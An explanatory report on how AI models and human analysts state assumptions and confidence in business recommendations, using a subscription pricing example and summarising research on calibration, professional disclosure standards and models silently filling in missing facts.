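# Confidence and unstated assumptions in AI business recommendations, compared with careful human analysis

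## What a qualified recommendation contains

People ask large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, business questions such as what to charge, where to invest and how much demand to expect. These questions rarely include every fact needed to answer them, so whoever answers has to make assumptions. Professional standards require analysts to write down the important ones, but a model may give a firm recommendation without indicating that it rests on a guess.

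A *qualified recommendation* is advice in which the adviser states the material assumptions, how sure they are, and what would change the advice. A *material assumption* is one that, if false, would change the recommendation or move the figure enough to matter. A *silent assumption* is a material assumption that the adviser relies on but does not state.

### The subscription case

A firm has 1,000 subscribers. Each pays $50 and costs the firm $20 to serve. Should it charge $55?

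At the moment each subscriber leaves the firm $30 after costs, so profit is $30,000. At $55 each one leaves $35. If nobody cancelled, profit would rise to $35,000, but a price rise usually drives some people away. Call the share who leave *x*. Then:

profit at $55 = 1,000 × (1 − *x*) × $35

If 8% leave, 920 subscribers remain and profit is $32,200, so the rise pays. If 20% leave, 800 remain and profit is $28,000, so it does not. The advice reverses where the new profit equals the old one:

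35,000 × (1 − *x*) = 30,000

*x* = 1 − 30/35 = 1/7, or about 14.3%

Counted in people, the firm can lose 142 subscribers and still come out $30 ahead. The 143rd cancellation puts it $5 behind.

For any price rise, the share of unit sales a firm can lose before profit falls is the rise divided by the sum of the old margin and the rise, here 5/(30 + 5). In an example from *Break Even*, an explainer by the pricing consultancy Impact Pricing, a firm with the same 60% margin raises its price by 20% and can lose 25% of its unit sales before profit falls. British government economists call the reversal point a "switching value". HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calculates one for an imaginary public project with a planned initial investment of £2 million. Setting the project's net value to zero and solving for the investment gives £2,582,000, so the investment can overrun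 by £582,000 before the project stops being worth doing.

The firm's question is *underspecified* because it leaves out *x*, and the right answer depends on *x*. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes underspecified questions from ambiguous ones, whose wording supports more than one reading. An underspecified question makes clear what the person wants but lacks a fact needed to work out the answer. "Should we charge $55?" is hard to misread, which is partly why the missing fact is so easy to overlook.

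The second gap concerns the $20, which the calculations above treat as money the firm saves whenever a subscriber leaves. If it is instead a share of rent and salaries, which the firm pays regardless, each cancellation costs the full $55 and the reversal point drops to 9.1% (1 − 50/55). Losing 10% of subscribers would then make the price rise a mistake. Other assumptions hardly matter. If a payment processor takes 3% of the extra $5, for example, the reversal point moves only from 14.3% to 13.9%, which few advisers would mention.

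### Two replies to the firm

Here are two invented replies. The first is flat:

> I recommend raising the price to $55. With this modest 10% increase, your margin per subscriber goes from $30 to $35, and profit will rise to about $32,200.

The second is qualified:

> I recommend raising the price to $55 if you expect to lose fewer than about 14% of subscribers. I have no data on your customers, so I estimated that 8% would leave, which would raise profit from $30,000 to $32,200. Anything from 4% to 20% is plausible, and at 20% profit would fall to $28,000. I think there is about a three in four chance that you would lose fewer than 14%. Cancellation figures from an earlier price rise would be better than my estimate. If you would still pay the $20 cost per subscriber after someone leaves, the limit is closer to 9%.

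Both replies recommend the same action and give the same profit figure. A reader could work out the 8% from the flat reply by dividing $32,200 by $35 to get 920 subscribers and working back from there, but few people will. A manager who remembers that 18% of subscribers left after the last increase can see at once from the second reply that the advice no longer holds, but would find nothing in the flat reply to compare the 18% with.

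### Disclosure, tone and calibration

The second reply sounds less confident than the first and also differs in what it discloses. Neither difference shows whether the adviser's confidence was justified.

Take disclosure and tone. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". An adviser can hedge every sentence and disclose nothing:

> A rise to $55 could be worth considering. It may well improve profitability, although results can vary, and it would probably be wise to monitor customer feedback.

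The reply never mentions that the whole decision turns on how many subscribers leave. The opposite combination is just as easy to write:

> I recommend charging $55 unless you expect to lose 143 or more subscribers (about 14.3%), because you would then make less than you do now. If 8% leave, you would make $2,200 more.

That reply has no hedges, and a reader can check all of it.

Models also sometimes hedge without stating what they have assumed. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions in May 2026. Each question was given once in full and once with its key reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models requested clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions, and answered the rest.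 By the study's figures, roughly a fifth of those answers included a hedge, but only 5.7% stated an assumed reference or noted that something was missing. These were trivia and exam questions, and the models are not the strongest available, so the rates should not be applied to business advice, although models probably hedge without stating their assumptions there too.

OpenAI has treated stating assumptions and expressing uncertainty as separate duties in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and "Express uncertainty" as separate guidelines in an earlier version. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz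 (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

Stating an assumption lets the reader catch it if it is wrong, but does not make the answer correct. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined how research agents, which are models that search and write reports, handle underspecified requests. In three of four conditions, answer quality fell further when an agent stated an assumption than when it continued without detecting the gap in the request. This may be because agents mainly detect large gaps.

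A figure can also be accurate and still mislead. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian mutual fund sold in two plans with the same portfolio but different fees. Over three years, one plan returned 14.72% a year and the other 13.97%. If an assistant quotes an investor the return of the plan they don't hold, checking the number against the data would not catch the mistake, because the number itself is correct.

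*Calibration* is the match between an adviser's stated confidence and how often the claims prove right. Suppose an adviser tells each of ten firms that a price rise has an 80% chance of paying. If eight of the rises pay, the adviser is well calibrated, at least on that small sample. If only five do, the adviser shows *overconfidence*, which is stated or implied confidence higher than accuracy supports. The equivalent measure for ranges is *coverage*, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. If an adviser gives ten firms a "90% range" for cancellations, about nine of the ranges should contain the true figure.

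A single outcome can't show any of this. If the firm raises its price and loses 6% of its subscribers, both replies turn out right, but the flat one may have been a lucky guess. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful either. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones.

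An adviser can also be right to recommend something firmly without being very sure of the outcome. Suppose a price rise can lead only to a loss of 8%, which gains the firm $2,200, or a loss of 20%, which costs it $2,000. The rise then increases profit on average if the chance of the smaller loss is above about 48% (2,000/4,200). An adviser who puts that chance at 60% can say "do it" to a firm that can afford the bad outcome, but would be overconfident to say "profit will rise".

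### Why a model's tone can mislead

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Suppose that, at some point in answering the firm's question, the model gives "raise" a probability of 55% and "hold" 45%. Software that always picks the most likely token will print "raise" every time, as it would if the split were 99 to 1, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the printed word.

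*Internal confidence* is how sure a model is, as measured from its token probabilities or from repeated answers. The same advice can be worded in many ways ("yes", "go ahead", "I would raise it"), which splits the probability between them. Researchers therefore collect several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing and measure how much the groups disagree. *Linguistic confidence* is how sure an answer sounds to a reader, judged from its wording. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, tie it to the probability a listener would give a claim after hearing it, which is lower for "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" than for "Bournemouth".

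Ji and colleagues then looked for the source of that doubtful tone in three small models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B. They found a single direction in the models' internal activity that controls it, and could make a model sound more or less doubtful by adding or subtracting that direction. In Llama, the correlation between doubtful wording and disagreement among repeated answers was 0.59 on one set of questions and 0.05 on another, so tone varies somewhat independently of how much the answers disagree.

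Asking a model to rate its confidence does not solve the problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 open models rate their own confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the models' token probabilities. Across questions, the two correlated only weakly, at 0.135 on average. The ratings can still have an internal basis. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced the ratings of Gemma 3 27B to an evaluation that forms as the model finishes its answer and holds information beyond the token probabilities. But a stated rating can omit much of the information inside a model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models tuned to follow instructions give near-maximum confidence ratings more than 90% of the time, whether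 they are right or wrong, even though measurements of their internal activity separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

Most of this evidence comes from open models, because most commercial systems do not expose token probabilities. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that GPT-5, a commercial model, conveyed confidence poorly in words, as did most leading models of its time, though careful prompting helped.

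Even a model whose tone exactly matched its internal confidence could mislead the subscription firm. If the model assumes an 8% loss every time, it will recommend the rise every time, and its internal confidence will be high by the repeated-answers measure. That measure detects disagreement between answers, not an assumption they all share, so disclosure has to be judged separately.

### When a flat answer is the right one

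Sometimes the firm should get an unqualified "yes". *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) applies a strict rule to short test stories, under which a model should convey certainty if the evidence is enough to derive the answer logically, and uncertainty otherwise. Business evidence almost never meets that standard. A more workable rule is to give an unqualified answer when no plausible assumption would change the advice.

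Suppose the firm's records show that it lost between 2% and 10% of its subscribers after earlier rises of this size, and that it does save the $20 when someone leaves. Profit at $55 would then be between $31,500 and $34,300. That whole range is above $30,000, so the advice to raise the price needs no hedge. HM Treasury's imaginary project also remains worth doing when analysts test its equipment costs. If those costs are 40% above forecast, the worst case the analysts consider reasonable, net value falls from £582,000 to £432,000. On those figures, equipment would have to cost about two and a half times the forecast to reverse the decision. Any profit or value figure given with the advice still needs its assumption stated, because a different assumption can change the figure without changing the decision.

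Yona and colleagues note that if a model hedges everything, readers can't tell its doubtful advice from its safe advice.

Where the missing fact could change the answer, Yadav and colleagues propose an order of preference. The adviser should first use the person's own facts, if they are known. Otherwise, it should state the basis of the answer and name the alternatives that matter. It should ask a question only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data cannot supply one. The subscription firm falls under the second step because 8% is a usable starting point, and the reversal point shows how far off that figure can be before the recommendation changes. It also helps to give the reason for the doubt, as Yona and colleagues want hedges to do. If the firm reads "I have no data on your cancellations" rather than "Customers are hard to predict," it knows to check its own billing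 records.

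## What careful analysts state, and how often their confidence is justified

Several professions require their members to write something close to the qualified reply. Their rules differ in wording, but all require advisers to show which parts of their advice are known and which are assumed.

### What the rules require

The American rules for intelligence analysts came out of a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which US intelligence agencies produced in October 2002. The estimate gave confidence levels without explaining them. Congress responded with a 2004 law under which reviewers check whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties", as the National Intelligence University recounts, and a directive on analytic standards followed in 2007.

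The version now in force is *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since amended. Analysts should distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgments. They should state an assumption if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap in the evidence, and explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name developments that would change the judgment. In the subscription case, the 8% fills a gap, and the argument depends on it. One development to name would be the number of cancellations in the week after the firm announces the rise.

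The directive also fixes the meaning of probability words, a problem that goes back to 1951. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, describe a policymaker who could not tell what an estimate meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what they understood by it. Their answers ran from odds of 1 to 4 up to 4 to 1, or from 20% to 80%. Analysts must now take their terms from one of two sets:

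| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Both the "three in four chance" in the qualified reply and a 56% chance would count as "likely", so the firm learns more from the number than from the word.

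Likelihood is also different from confidence in the evidence, and analysts must not put the two in one sentence. An adviser who followed this rule might write: "It is likely that you would lose fewer than 14% of subscribers. I have low confidence in that estimate because I have no data on your customers." ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to lower the risk of being wrong, which rules out vague replies like "a rise could be worth considering".

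Investment analysts have a similar duty. *Standard V(B) Communication with Clients and Prospective Clients* (2024), from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, requires members to separate fact from opinion, disclose significant limitations and include the factors that matter to a recommendation. In one of its examples, a mining analyst estimates from drilling samples that a property holds more than 500,000 ounces of gold, then recommends the shares "based on the fact that the company has 500,000 ounces". This breaks the standard because the figure is an opinion, however carefully it was calculated. The same mistake appears in the flat reply's statement that the firm's profit "will rise to about $32,200".

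However, the standard may not cover assumptions that the analyst never noticed. Members must disclose the significant risks they know about. Failing to notice a risk may point to poor research, but it may not breach this rule.

Actuaries, who price insurance and pensions, face a test that is easier to apply. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *ASOP No. 41, Actuarial Communications* (2010), an actuary's report should identify the methods, assumptions and data clearly enough for another qualified actuary to judge whether the work is reasonable. An actuary who issues a report without stating who chose an assumption takes responsibility for that assumption. The board is revising the standard and took comments on a third draft until June 2026.

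The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) expects British actuaries to give a reason for each material assumption, describe any alternatives they considered and show how sensitive the results are to their main judgments. Its *TAS 100* (2023) also covers assumptions that come from the client. If the subscription firm insisted on assuming a 2% loss and the actuary thought this far too low, the actuary should indicate how much that assumption affects the result. Actuaries must also leave out immaterial information that obscures what matters, so adding every conceivable caveat would not satisfy the standard.

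The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarizes a study in which Marcoci and colleagues asked people to rate intelligence products against the US standards. Single raters were unreliable, and it took at least three to give a dependable assessment.

### Finding the assumptions

An adviser can only disclose an assumption after noticing it. Intelligence agencies teach analysts to find their assumptions with a *key assumptions check*. The analyst writes down the current conclusion and lists every premise that must be true for it to hold, including those that seem too obvious to mention. The analyst then asks why each premise should be believed, whether it could have been true once but not now, and what would show that it was false. Finally, the analyst strikes out the premises the conclusion doesn't need, leaving a list of those to disclose and monitor.

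Applied to the subscription firm, the conclusion is "raise the price to $55". The premises might be:

- About 8% of subscribers will leave.
- The firm saves $20 whenever one does.
- Competitors will hold their prices.
- New customers will keep signing up at the same rate.

The qualified reply covers the first two. A competitor's price matters only because it affects cancellations and sign-ups, so it needs no separate entry. Neither reply mentioned new customers, and the arithmetic so far includes only existing ones.

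Suppose 5% of subscribers leave in an ordinary month and 50 new ones replace them, which keeps the total at 1,000. If the higher price puts some newcomers off and the departure rate stays at 5%, the total falls until departures and sign-ups balance again. With 45 sign-ups a month, it settles at 900 (45/0.05) and monthly profit at $31,500. With 42, it settles at 840 and profit at $29,400, less than the firm makes now. Profit again drops below its current level if the fall exceeds 14.3%, this time in sign-ups. The price rise could reduce profit in the long run even if no existing subscriber cancelled because of it.

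The firm could test how many subscribers would leave by charging $55 to 200 of them picked at random. If 8% left, there would be about 16 extra cancellations, and if 20% left, about 40, a difference too large to be due to chance. At 20%, the trial would cost the firm $400 in profit, compared with $2,000 if it raised everyone's price. To learn how the higher price affects sign-ups, the firm would also have to show it to some new visitors.

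Such techniques may not make analysts more accurate. Mandel and Tetlock argue that they spread through intelligence agencies because influential insiders endorsed them, without evidence that they work. In one experiment on a different technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts trained and instructed to use it judged probabilities less consistently than colleagues who reasoned in their own way. That finding may not apply to the key assumptions check. In the subscription case, at least, anyone can verify the results of the check by redoing the arithmetic.

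The management scholars Rita McGrath and Ian MacMillan designed *discovery-driven planning*, which they published in 1995, for new ventures, where a firm has many assumptions and few facts. Planning starts from the profit that would make the venture worthwhile and works backwards. Imagine that the subscription firm wants to sell a training course and would want $6,000 a month from it. The course would sell for $100 and cost $40 per student to deliver, and an instructor would cost $3,000 a month. The steps are then:

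1. **Work back from the profit.** The firm needs $9,000 a month before paying the instructor. At $60 a student, that means 150 sales.
2. **Set out the operations.** If the firm sells only through its mailing list of 6,000 people, one in forty has to buy every month.
3. **List the assumptions.** The 2.5% response is the most doubtful of them, particularly because the firm would be writing to the same people each month.
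4. **Attach each assumption to a milestone.** Before hiring anyone, the firm emails 500 people and offers places on the first course. At 2.5% it should get 12 or 13 orders.
5. **Revise the plan at each milestone.** If three orders come in, the firm recalculates or stops, having spent almost nothing.

Analysts use a key assumptions check to examine a conclusion already reached. A firm that uses discovery-driven planning instead delays the conclusion and replaces its guesses with facts on a schedule, starting with the guesses that are cheapest to test.

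### How often experts are right when they are sure

An analyst can disclose every assumption and still misjudge the odds. Financial executives misjudge them badly, at least when they forecast the stock market. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 40 quarterly surveys of US executives, mostly chief financial officers, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive gave an expected return on the S&P 500 share index for the next year, a low figure they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If their estimates were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the low and high figures about 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

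The ranges were far too narrow. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the equivalent span of actual one-year returns since 1950 was 42.2 points. The exact coverage figure should be read with some caution, because the period included the 2008 crash and thousands of forecasts shared the same few market outcomes. But even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, coverage was only 59%. Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, because executives who did badly on a compound-growth puzzle gave ranges no narrower than the rest.

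Forecasting the stock market is not a finance chief's job, but finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found that people who run clinical trials were also too optimistic about their own work. On average, they gave their trials a 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% did.

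Finance chiefs appear to have done worse in later surveys. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) found that their ranges contained the actual return 24.0% of the time from late 2011 to 2017. Over the whole study, their average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, so they were not too optimistic overall, but they underestimated how far a single year's return could stray from the average.

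National security officials also claim too much certainty. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on 1,894 military officers and civilians from more than forty countries, who judged how likely various statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Making every judgment less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of the officials. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys did about as well.

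Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts against what happened. The forecasts came from reports on the Middle East and Africa that one Canadian government intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. One forecast was that "It is very unlikely [1/10] that either of these countries will" launch an offensive war within six months. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Where they erred, they were usually too cautious, so events they rated 75% likely happened more than 75% of the time. They were more underconfident on difficult forecasts than on easy ones, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

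The main results leave out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers because they were too vague to judge clearly whether they had come true. Including them with partial scores made the unit look only slightly less accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2017) later scored a larger collection of forecasts in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which again showed very good calibration with some underconfidence.

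The political experts in Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* did much worse. As Mandel and Barnes summarise it, they beat undergraduates but lost to statistical models, and they were overconfident. Experience did not help them. The best experts' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, against 76% for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Results for American intelligence fall in between. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites one study in which estimates of nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time, and another in which forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

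Equity analysts come closest to giving business advice. Some investment banks have them publish a bull, a base and a bear case for each company. These scenarios capture risk, in that a wider gap between the bull and bear values tends to go with larger valuation errors in the long run. Analysts can therefore tell risky companies from safe ones, but this doesn't show that their ranges are calibrated, since an analyst whose ranges were all three times too narrow could still rank the companies correctly. The headline forecast is less dependable. Piotroski and Joos found in *The Best of All Possible Worlds* that its position among the analyst's own scenarios reflects behavioural factors as well as the company's risks.

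### Why some groups do better

The difference is partly due to what the researchers measured. The finance chiefs and security officials gave their first impressions in surveys. The Canadian analysts chose what to forecast, usually consulted other experts and officials, and needed a manager to approve the draft. The results therefore compare individuals' quick guesses with an organisation's considered view. Most business advice from a colleague or consultant is probably closer to a quick guess.

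Mandel and Barnes think accountability matters most. The Canadian analysts had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical readers, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their forecasts anonymously and in bulk. The analysts were also more cautious about forecasts that mattered more to policymakers, which fits this explanation. But nobody randomly assigned analysts to strict or lenient managers, and Mandel warned in Policy Options that the studies differ in too many ways for quick explanations.

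Feedback is the more familiar remedy. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players are very well calibrated, and both find out soon and often whether they were right. Finance chiefs wait a year for each result and learn little from it. Boutros and colleagues tracked individuals across surveys and found that after the market fell outside someone's range, that person's next range was only about 2 points wider, when it needed to be about 28 points wider. By the ninth miss, they no longer widened their ranges at all. The Canadian analysts did well without any systematic feedback. Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. Training may do more than waiting for results, since two minutes of it significantly reduced the security officials' overconfidence.

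Requiring a set format for stating confidence does not by itself make anyone calibrated. The officials were about as overconfident when they answered with terms such as "likely" and "almost certain" as when they gave percentages. Numerical probabilities do let readers check forecasts against outcomes. In the Canadian reports, about 16% of the forecasts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too imprecise to translate into a probability.

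Once an organisation has scored its forecasts, it can correct for its systematic errors. Mandel and Barnes tried moving the unit's 75% forecasts up to 90%, its 25% forecasts down to 10%, and so on across the scale. The average gap between stated and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to fit it, so it would probably help less with new ones. It would also make finance chiefs' forecasts worse, because they need the opposite correction. Similarly, a general warning against overconfidence could make the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse. Mandel and Tetlock fear that such warnings mostly push people from one error to the other.

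### The reward for sounding certain

Commercial advisers may face the opposite pressure. Suppose two consultants both believe that raising the price to $55 has a 75% chance of increasing profit. One gives that probability, and the other says only that profit will rise. Three times out of four, the second consultant is right and looks like the better judge, even though both knew the same amount. If clients rehire on that impression, they will end up with advisers who leave out their doubts. Experiments are needed to show how readers actually respond to uncertain advice, and a later section covers them.

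Something similar may happen inside firms. Ben-David and colleagues cite Goel and Thakor's theoretical argument that overconfident managers take large risks and so either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious managers stay in the middle. If so, the people who make a firm's largest decisions would be more overconfident than the colleagues they overtook. The survey does not test this directly, but seniority did not prevent narrow ranges. For ten-year forecasts, older and better-educated executives were worse calibrated.

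"Careful analyst" therefore describes a standard that some people meet under some conditions. A consultant who advises the subscription firm may have no manager checking the 8%, may never write it down and may never hear how many subscribers left. Many advisers in that position would probably give the flat reply too. A model that gives that reply falls short of the professional standard, but it may do no worse than the person the firm would otherwise have asked.

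## How models fill in facts that a question leaves out

To advise the subscription firm, a model needs a figure for how many subscribers will leave, which the firm hasn't given. It may take one from its *context*, all the text it has to work with, including any tables, search results or database records. If the context has no suitable figure, the model uses a default, such as a typical cancellation rate. It then writes an answer that holds for the figure it used, often without mentioning that figure. Yadav and colleagues call this *frame collapse*, meaning that the model settles on one reading of an underspecified question without establishing or stating it.

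According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, users rarely know what information the model lacks, and longer conversations make the problem worse because later answers build on the early assumption. If the firm then asks for a revenue forecast and a hiring plan, both will use the same assumed 8%.

People often leave relevant facts out of their questions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, three junior researchers used a research agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions when the answers disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the original lacked. The most common omissions were the scope, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), a precise technical term (37%) and what the person wanted from the answer (33%). These figures cover only three people and the questions whose answers disappointed them, so they don't show how often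 people omit facts in general.

Even the questions that researchers use to test models can leave out necessary details. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used an automatic classifier, which was correct about three-quarters of the time, to estimate that 16% of the questions in one widely used set and 53% in another were underspecified. They then had a model add the missing details. On one set, GPT-4o's score on the affected questions rose from 34.6% to 51.8%. The rewriting model could see the correct answers, so this gain is an upper limit on the effect of adding the details.

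A missing definition can matter as much as a missing number. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how the ratings of low-budget horror films relate to their budgets, with no definition of "low-budget". The code that reproduces the published result uses a limit of $1 million, and a different limit would give a different correlation. An assistant can state the limit it chose or ask for one.

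As noted earlier, Yadav and colleagues prefer stating the basis of an answer to asking the user for missing details. For example, if an investor hasn't said which plan they hold, the assistant should give the returns for both plans and label each one. Tax questions take more work because the assistant has to gather the investor's facts, apply the rule to them and check that the rule is still in force.

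### A figure that almost fits

Yadav and colleagues chose Indian mutual funds because the definitions are formal enough to compute the right answer under every reading of a question. They list five defensible answers to "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?", from 13.66% to 15.67% a year. The answer depends on the plan, the period, whether the fund pays out, and whether the investor invested once or monthly.

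In one test of ambiguous data, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B answered 22 questions, each in one precise and two vague wordings. A lookup tool returned no data, a single record whose field name did not fully identify its figure, or every candidate figure with a clear label. For 14 of the questions, the single record did not contain the quantity requested, and the models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 when they received it. When they received the clearly labelled figures for the same questions, they gave 7 wrong answers out of 126. Across all the usable questions with a single record, the models asked the user a question in only 1 of 162 answers.

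One question asked for the net inflow into equity funds, the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The record's "growth" field contained 84,955, the month's change in the funds' total assets, which also includes market movements. GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of Rs. 84,955 crore (a crore is 10 million), 2.9 times the true figure of Rs. 29,329 crore. Yadav and colleagues call this a *mislabel*, because the model attaches the user's term to a figure that measures something else. They use *silent reading* for an answer that is true under another interpretation but leaves that interpretation unstated.

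Mislabeling a figure can reverse a conclusion. All nine of the models' answers to another question included the claim that funds that invest in large Indian companies had beaten the Nifty 50 share index, with the index's return given as 7.6%. That figure excludes dividends, but the regulator requires funds to compare themselves with the index including dividends. With dividends, the index returned 8.9%, more than the funds' 8.2%.

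Wrong answers may have dropped from 96 to 7 because the labelled data had clearer names, because it contained the figure the user wanted, or both. To separate these causes, the researchers tested three small models on the single record with its fields accurately renamed. Mislabels fell from 42 to 10 of 54 answers when the new name revealed that the figure was for a different company, fund, plan or method. They fell only from 59 to 57 of 72 when it revealed a quantity closely related to the one requested, such as the change in assets. The researchers treat this split as exploratory, but it suggests that clear field names won't prevent models from confusing closely related quantities.

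Newer models did not all do better. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong in 99 of the 126 answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 38 and mostly pointed out the problem or asked about it. These counts are somewhat high because the scoring rules treated an answer as wrong if it correctly named what its figure measured but did not mention the alternative. An AI model scored the answers, and a person trained in finance who rechecked 50 of them largely agreed with its scores.

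The same error could occur when a firm connects a model to its billing system. A field called "churn" might hold the share of revenue lost in an ordinary month, say 3%. If a model treats that as the share of subscribers who would leave after a price rise, it will recommend $55 and cite a real number from the firm's records.

### Two figures in the order of the table

Models handled details missing from a question much better when they were given every figure with a label. Yadav and colleagues gave eleven recent models real records for ten funds. Some questions didn't say which plan the investor held. Others came from someone "investing since 2021" who didn't say whether they had invested a lump sum or paid in monthly. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the missing detail in every answer the study could score. Across all eleven models, 149 of 713 answers didn't mention it. Llama 4 Maverick,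 gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.5-122B and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 140 of those.

The clean result for the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, needs some caution because they also scored the answers, and the study counted only answers on which they agreed. A third model reread 160 of their answers and found none that silently settled on one reading. If every scoring disagreement over answers produced with tools counted against them, up to 10% of those answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% from GPT-6.1 Sol would count as silently settling on one reading.

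All 81 answers that did not mention the investing pattern assumed the investor had paid in one lump sum, although "I have been investing" suggests repeated payments. Nothing in the table pointed to a lump sum, so the models were assuming it by default.

The order of the table's columns also affected the answers. In 130 of the 145 answers that showed both plans, the model listed the plan from the first column first. When the researchers swapped the columns, the plan listed first changed in 61 of 84 matched pairs. This is a milder fault than frame collapse because the answers included and labelled both figures, though the researchers did not test whether readers act on the first figure. Grok 4.7 went further and called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in 8 of 10 answers when that plan's column came first, but in none when it came second.

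### Facts about the person asking

Sometimes the missing fact is in the user's own records, and the model only has to look it up. To test this case, Yadav and colleagues gave an agent tools for reading an investor's profile, holdings and fund prices, then asked it about two sales.

In one case, the investor was not resident in India for tax purposes and had made Rs. 52,835 on a Rs. 500,000 investment. India withholds 31.2% of such a gain, so Rs. 536,350 would reach the investor's bank. An agent that overlooks the investor's non-resident status would report Rs. 552,835. In the other case, a resident had already gained Rs. 60,000 that year, which used up part of an annual tax exemption. The correct tax was Rs. 26,145. Ignoring the earlier gains gives Rs. 18,345, and applying a rule that India replaced in July 2024 gives Rs. 23,516.

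The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 for most of the runs because both had failed in earlier trials, so the results show how the fault arises but not how common it is. When the profile left out the investor's residence, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that the residence was missing. GPT-4.1, whose training data ended before July 2024, applied the old tax rule.

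GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the deciding fact unprompted and answered both cases correctly in all 20 runs. Twenty correct runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16% on these two cases, and they are weak evidence about other cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash had done badly with the ambiguous records, so a model that avoids silent assumptions in one setting may still make them in another.

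Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the deciding fact much more often when the fact was required than when it was only mentioned. It looked up the fact in 2 of 10 runs with no prompting, and in 1 of 10 when a tool's description mentioned it. When a tool or a one-line checklist required the fact, the model looked it up in 10 of 10 runs and then got both cases right.

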